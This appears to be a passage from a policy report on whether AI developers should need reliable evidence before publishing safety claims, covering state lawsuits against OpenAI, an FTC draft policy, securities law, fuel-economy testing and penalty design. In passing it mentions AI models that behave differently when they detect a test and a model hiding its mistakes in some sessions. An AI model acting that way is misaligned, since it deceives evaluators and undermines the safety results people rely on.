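The alleged promises also don't closely match the alleged testing failures. The Florida Attorney General quotes broad assurances, such as OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", and much of the marketing in the complaint dates from 2025 and 2026. The detailed allegations about testing concern GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. OpenAI could argue that the assurances were puffery or weren't about that model's tests. The claim would be much stronger if Florida found a statement from GPT-4o's launch that described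 the model's testing as thorough.

Florida may be able to win on other grounds without such a statement. It separately alleges that offering a dangerous product without adequate testing was unfair, whatever OpenAI said about it, and that the company was negligent. On deception, courts applying Florida's law must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of federal law, so the state could argue that OpenAI needed a reasonable basis for its safety claims when it made them. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

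Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. That would go far beyond advertising law, which can require proof only when a company makes a claim.

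### The FTC's proposal on suppressed accuracy

The FTC has also proposed a way to infer promises from AI companies' general marketing. On 1 July 2026, it published a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led customers to expect the best answer their systems can give, so a company deceives those customers if it secretly steers the system away from a correct answer to serve some other aim.

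The proposal covers deliberate steering and doesn't treat mistakes caused by a model's technical limits as deception. An example of steering is a developer training a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in a factual answer. A company could do this if it told users prominently, but not if it buried the disclosure in its terms of service.

None of this is directly about system cards or test scores. A developer that reported a badly measured refusal rate would not be steering an answer. But the FTC's way of inferring promises could matter for safety claims. The marketing it quotes includes Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". If the FTC can enforce "accurate" as a promise, it might be able to enforce "safe" too, which would weaken a puffery defence.

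The proposal could also create a problem for safeguards. If a model quietly leaves the dangerous steps out of an answer about making a weapon, it puts safety ahead of a complete answer. Unlike an open refusal, this could mislead users about the answer, and under a broad reading of the proposal, the developer might need to tell them that it can happen.

In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. These civil-liberties and consumer groups argue that a model's outputs reflect its developer's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. They say that to enforce accuracy, the FTC would have to decide which views in a model's outputs were distortions. They compare this to ordering a newspaper either to change its editorial practices or to print a disclaimer that satisfies the government.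 They also object that developers would have to describe their own values as conflicting with accuracy.

The FTC asserts that consumers expect AI systems to be free of undisclosed ideological aims. In their comments, the groups point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data to support this, even though it reminds companies in the same document that they must have evidence for their own claims.

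These objections are much weaker against a case about the 99% claim. The groups accept that the FTC can act against false claims about what a product does, and they cite its cases against Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv as proper uses of its power. A company that loses such a case can stop making the claim without changing its model, whereas under the proposal it might have to change the model's answers or add a disclaimer.

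The groups think current benchmarks are too unreliable for the government to require companies to publish scores on them, and cite the review by Bean and colleagues. But they say benchmarks could help substantiate claims that developers make voluntarily. Constitutional objections to forcing a developer to publish a refusal rate therefore don't easily apply to a rule requiring it to have evidence for a rate it advertises.

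The statement was still a draft when the comment period closed on 31 July. A final version would tell companies how the FTC intends to apply existing deception law, but it would not be a binding rule, and courts could disagree.

### Statements to investors

Florida alleges that OpenAI used deception to increase its market value, but the state is suing to protect consumers and the public, not shareholders. Investors can sue separately under Rule 10b-5, a federal securities rule that bans materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. They must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, so an honest but careless safety test would rarely be enough to make the company liable.

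The law is stricter about the document a company files when it offers shares to the public. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in such a document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that told investors it believed its model was safe might have to disclose that it had skipped the tests it normally relies on. This comes close to the substantiation rule, because the company can be liable for implying that it has better grounds for an opinion than it does.

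A developer also couldn't withhold a bad result from investors just because it was statistically inconclusive. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued a company that had not disclosed reports linking its cold remedy to loss of smell. The company argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that information can be material to investors without being statistically significant. A handful of serious failures in a weapons test could likewise be material, although a company has no general duty to disclose everything investors might want to know.

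### The easiest and hardest claims to challenge

The FTC would have an easy case against a company that advertised an invented score, used a percentage measured on one product to sell another, or called a test independent after helping to write the report. It has brought cases against AI companies on similar facts, and it wouldn't need a new theory about safety.

The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a low score on a test of dangerous ability. Suppose a developer tests its model without tools, reports the method accurately in its system card, and concludes that the model can't help hackers. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC could argue that the test was too weak to support that conclusion. The developer would answer that it had disclosed its method and that experts disagree about elicitation, which is the kind of dispute the court in *ONY* refused to settle. The FTC would have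 a better chance if the developer repeated the conclusion in a launch announcement without mentioning the missing tools.

The proof rule would be even harder to apply to judgements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic was giving an opinion when it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold. A regulator could ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for that opinion, but there is no accepted standard for how much evidence is enough.

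California's lawsuit could at least establish whether a developer's statements about its internal tests count as commercial speech, but it could also end without an answer. In the case against Nike, the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the company's appeal and then dismissed it without deciding the free-speech question. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, and no court ruled on whether its statements about the factories were true.

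## Should developers need reliable evidence before they publish?

Courts could take years to decide whether advertising law covers system cards. Legislators could settle the matter sooner by requiring developers to have adequate evidence for an AI safety result before publishing it in any document. The case for this requirement has four premises: people rely on safety results, people can't check those results, developers gain from favourable results, and unproven claims crowd out honest ones. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

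### Reliance, checking and gain

There is little direct evidence that people rely on safety results. Few consumers read system cards, and a business can try a model before buying it. But under California's SB 53, developers report their own assessments of catastrophic risk, and they use the same results to decide whether to release a model. People who have never heard of these results still depend on them, including anyone a poisoner might harm with a chatbot's help.

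The second premise is stronger. Drivers can check a car's fuel economy by keeping their petrol receipts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had received complaints about Hyundai's mileage figures before it announced in 2012 that the figures were wrong, according to its account in the National Law Review. Customers can't easily check a model's refusal rate for requests about biological weapons. They might lose their accounts for trying, and few could tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Experts often lack the test settings they would need. However, outsiders can rerun public benchmarks on released models, so the case for a duty is strongest for private tests.

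Developers gain from favourable results, which help them launch and sell a model. There is less evidence that they invent numbers. Epoch AI found no significant exaggeration when it compared ability scores, and Anthropic has published results that embarrass it. The greater danger is a weak test, because a company can truthfully report a reassuringly low hacking score after testing the model without tools.

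### Do unproven claims crowd out honest ones?

The fourth premise comes from the economist George Akerlof, whose 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* modelled a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At a price p of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75p, which is less than the price, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

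Something similar could happen to safety testing. Suppose ten developers all say they tested their models carefully. Careful testing costs $2 million, and customers would pay a developer an extra $10 million if they knew it had done the work. Customers can't tell which developers have, so if eight of the ten have, each developer gets an extra $8 million. The careful ones keep $6 million after paying for their tests, while the careless ones keep the full $8 million. A careful developer that stopped testing would save $2 million and lose only $1 million, because the loss of trust would be spread across all ten companies. If all but one stopped, each developer would get an extra $1 million, and the last careful one would lose money on its tests.

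This example leaves out reputation. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep good products on the market, and the leading AI developers have valuable brands to protect. But reputation protects buyers best when faults show up quickly. A bad car breaks down within months, but a safeguard against a rare catastrophe could be useless for years before anyone found out.

Environmental advertising offers a partial test of whether unreliable claims crowd out honest ones. EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* reports that over half of green claims in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded, and that this has caused distrust and confusion. The EEB is a network of environmental groups that campaigns for stricter rules. Its findings fit the first step in Akerlof's argument, in which buyers begin to discount every claim, but they don't show that honest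 companies stopped making claims. Some AI developers still publish long, detailed system cards, so the market for honest results hasn't collapsed. Unreliable evaluations could plausibly crowd out honest ones, but the case for requiring reliable evidence before publication rests mainly on the difficulty of checking results and the incentive to run weak tests.

### Silence, immature science and the cost to small firms

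If developers had to have reliable evidence before they published, they could avoid the requirement by publishing less. SB 53 would limit this for catastrophic risk, but developers mostly choose whether to publish results on honesty, flattery or child safety, so those results might disappear first. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring strong evidence only for strong conclusions. A developer could then publish any result, however weak the test, as long as it described the test accurately and claimed no more than it had found.

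Another objection is that the science is too immature for a fixed standard. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that AI researchers can't set a comparable number, because they lack data on how often failures occur, a clear list of the ways a system can fail, and systems whose behaviour stays the same. He would keep aviation's more general principle that the worse and less reversible the possible harm, the stronger the evidence should be.

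Under Navaie's proposed code, reviewers grade research records and don't certify any system as safe. They check, for example, whether researchers reported their failures, matched their claims to their evidence and commissioned a hostile replication. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between raters was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trial was very small, but it suggests that people can agree on whether evidence is well documented before they agree on what score is safe. But a flexible standard leaves developers unsure whether their evidence will satisfy a regulator. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing worked examples.

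Checks could also favour large firms, because even the cheapest audit could ruin a start-up. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem, and ordinary advertising law would still apply to them.

Delay is a more serious objection, because it can also hold back safety improvements. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was far more vulnerable to prompt injection than its successor, and a month's wait for approval of the new model's results would have left users with the more vulnerable model for longer. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every release, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to keep evidence on file.

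### Asking more of reassurance than of warnings

A strict duty could also suppress early warnings. If a researcher sees a model hide its mistakes in three sessions out of 40, the public should hear about it before anyone has run a large study. A rule would allow this if it required more proof to claim that a model is safe than to warn that it may be dangerous.

The reason for the asymmetry is that the two kinds of error have different costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if people wrongly treat it as safe, and C the cost of needless precautions if they wrongly treat it as dangerous. Treating the model as safe has the lower expected cost only if

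p × L < (1 − p) × C, which means p < C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the cost of the precautions, the probability of danger must be below 1% to justify skipping them. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of danger has enough evidence to warn people but far too little to reassure them.

US fuel-economy labels already work somewhat like this. According to EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, the agency makes manufacturers revise a label if new information shows that its miles-per-gallon figure is too high. A figure that is too low mainly hurts the manufacturer.

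However, companies can also benefit from issuing warnings about AI. A developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's ability, and a warning about a rival's model may win customers. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore warnings. If researchers issue 20 warnings that each have a 5% chance of being right, about 19 will probably be wrong.

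The lower standard should therefore cover warnings from developers about their own models and from independent researchers, but still require an accurate account of the test and its uncertainty. Some statements both warn and reassure, such as Anthropic's rating of its models' sabotage risk as "very low" but not fully negligible. A regulator could apply the higher standard if the company used such a statement to help justify a release.

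### Proof on file or approval in advance

The least disruptive design is to follow US advertising law, which has a company keep its evidence on file and produce it on demand. This doesn't delay publication, but regulators usually check the evidence only when they already suspect a problem. IntelliVision advertised for about five years that its software had "zero" bias before the FTC announced a complaint.

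The EU tried to go further with environmental claims. In March 2023, the European Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive, which would have required an accredited independent body to verify a company's claim before the company used it. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, companies would have had to base their claims on recognised scientific evidence and consider environmental impacts from a life-cycle perspective. The amount of proof would have varied with the type of claim, and not every claim would have needed a full life-cycle analysis. The proposal exempted the smallest businesses from some requirements, and national governments wanted to exempt simpler claims from outside verification.

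Parliament backed the proposal by 467 votes to 65 in March 2024, but it stalled during negotiations with the governments. In June 2025, the largest group in Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw it, citing "overly complex" procedures, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). Two days later, the Commission announced that it intended to do so. Holder reports in *Green Claims* that the Commission feared an "undue burden" on small businesses.

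The proposal then stalled for more than a year. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, the European Commission proposed to withdraw bills that lacked enough support. Austria's economic chamber, WKÖ (2026), welcomed what it called the definitive end of the Green Claims proposal, while the country's retail association, HV (2026), referred to a planned withdrawal.

Since 27 September 2026, a separate directive has banned companies from making vague claims such as "eco-friendly" without evidence. Fabian Klein, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law News that the directive refines the existing rules on misleading advertising and doesn't require claims to be validated before use. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies now have no clear way to prove their claims. Requiring AI developers to prove their claims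 could create the same problem if regulators didn't explain what evidence they would accept.

The proposal failed politically before anyone could see whether it worked. It also covered an unusually large market, since about three-quarters of products sold in the EU carry a green claim. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so checking their most important claims in advance would be a smaller job. But a system card may contain hundreds of claims, and releases come quickly, so advance approval is practical only for the few results that determine whether a potentially dangerous model is released.

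### Self-testing with spot checks

US carmakers test their own vehicles and report the results to the EPA. The agency independently tests about 15% of models each year, using pre-production cars that the manufacturers supply. It also tests cars already in use, and it picks some models for further testing after hearing from consumers and the industry.

The Hyundai-Kia case shows how this system can fail and then correct itself. In a fuel-economy test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, and technicians set the rollers to resist the car as much as a road would. To find the right setting, the manufacturer drives the car on a track, lets it coast in neutral from high speed, and measures how quickly it slows. If the manufacturer underestimates the resistance, the car burns less fuel in the laboratory than it will on the road.

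Hyundai and Kia appear to have made several choices that lowered the figure. According to the EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), they tested at temperatures that helped their cars coast farther, prepared the tyres for the best results, and picked favourable runs from a large number instead of using the average. In some cases, they relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. A laboratory that repeated only the roller test, using the companies' own setting, would have repeated the error. The EPA found the error by running its own coasting tests on production cars.

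In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia restated the fuel economy ratings of about 900,000 cars, or 35% of the 2011–13 models they had sold, according to WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Kia to Restate Fuel Economy After EPA Determines Tests Faulty*. Most ratings fell by only 1 or 2 mpg, but the Kia Soul's highway rating fell by 6 mpg, the largest correction, according to the EPA's announcement at the time. The companies also reimbursed owners, adding 15% for the inconvenience, according to CarAdvice's *Hyundai, Kia to reimburse US owners over false fuel efficiency claims*.

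Other errors came to light in different ways. Ford reported its own mistake and cut the combined rating of one Lincoln hybrid from 45 to 38 mpg. Regulators investigating the Volkswagen group's diesel cars found that software in some of its petrol cars changed how they shifted gears during the official test. This made the cars look more efficient than they were in normal driving. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test create a similar problem, and a spot check that repeats a familiar test may miss it.

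Spot checks are the most promising of the three designs for AI, because they cause little delay and don't require anyone to suspect a problem first. But an AI regulator would need equivalents of the EPA's prescribed test, in-house laboratory and legal power to correct a label, and evaluators haven't yet agreed on a standard test.

Euro NCAP offers a voluntary alternative. Since 1997, it has crash-tested new cars and published safety ratings that buyers can compare. Carmakers complained at first that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within months. Manufacturers now take part because cars with good ratings sell better. Euro NCAP also revises its tests as cars improve, and it warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

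A similar scheme could work well for qualities that AI customers want for themselves, such as resistance to prompt injection. It would probably work less well for safeguards against biological weapons, which, unlike a car's safety features, mostly protect people other than the buyer. Governments and large companies could strengthen the incentive by refusing to buy unrated models. Even in the car industry, voluntary ratings only supplement compulsory safety rules.

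### When a penalty deters

Under any of these designs, a company that cares only about money will avoid a misleading claim if

q × P > G

where q is the chance of detection, P is the penalty and G is the gain from the claim. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and a gain of $50 million, even certain detection doesn't deter. The company would still come out $49 million ahead. If the chance of detection were 15%, the penalty would have to exceed about $333 million.

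Other losses can make up the difference. The condition then becomes

q × (P + R + H) > G

where R is the business lost through a damaged reputation and H is the cost of a halted release. At a 50% chance of detection, the three losses must total more than $100 million. If a model earns $4 million a day, a 25-day halt costs $100 million by itself, so the power to stop a release can matter far more than the fine.

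Fines can also be larger. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day, so the total for a single violation would pass $50 million after 50 days. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for covered conduct. At that maximum, the expected fine would exceed a €50 million gain if the chance of detection were above 8.3%.

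In their 2014 settlement, Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty, spend about $50 million on better procedures and audits, and give up emission credits worth more than $200 million. The total was about $350 million, but forfeiting the credits only cancelled a gain, because the companies had never properly earned them. If the credits had been the whole gain, the total would have deterred a calculating company only if the chance of detection was above about 57%. This estimate leaves out any extra car sales, which would raise the threshold, and the payments to owners, which would lower it.

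Smaller penalties can still discourage carelessness. A developer that skips a $100,000 improvement to its test saves much less than $50 million, so a $1 million penalty makes the improvement worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 10%. This doesn't hold if the developer fears that a better test would delay the launch.

Heavy penalties for every result that later proved wrong would be unfair, because a careful test can mislead by chance. They would also discourage companies from publishing. A duty of proof avoids much of this problem by penalising a company for publishing without adequate evidence, whether or not the result proves wrong.

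### A graded standard

A workable rule could match the required evidence to how a developer uses a result. The scheme below combines elements of advertising law, fuel-economy testing, the reporting standards for AI tests and Navaie's principle of proportionate evidence. No regulator has adopted it.

| | Exploratory results and warnings | Release claims | Comparative marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "The model hid its mistakes in 3 of 40 early sessions" | "Refuses 99% of harmful requests in our consumer app" | "Refuses more harmful requests than our rival's model" |
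| Evidence needed | Accurate records of the test | A plan fixed in advance, the released version, realistic attacks, a checked grader and a large enough sample | The same quality of evidence for both models, with equal effort and comparable settings |
| What to disclose | Version, sample size and main limits | All similar runs, the uncertainty and the test conditions | Both versions, the date and any similar tests the rival won |
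| Outside check | None | Random spot checks, with confirmation before release where an error could contribute to mass deaths | An independent tester, or enough data for the rival to rerun the test |

The evidence required would depend on how a developer used a result. The developer could publish a rough experiment as exploratory, but would need release-level evidence to cite the same experiment in a launch announcement or as a reason to release the model.

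Comparing models takes larger samples than many developers might expect. If one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another refuses 98%, a test with 500 independent requests for each will usually fail to show a statistically significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 2,300 requests for each model.

Confirmation before release would be the hardest part to implement, because it could delay a launch and few evaluators are qualified to do it. Evaluators already working inside the companies could shorten that delay by checking the test plan and early results while the developer is still training the model.
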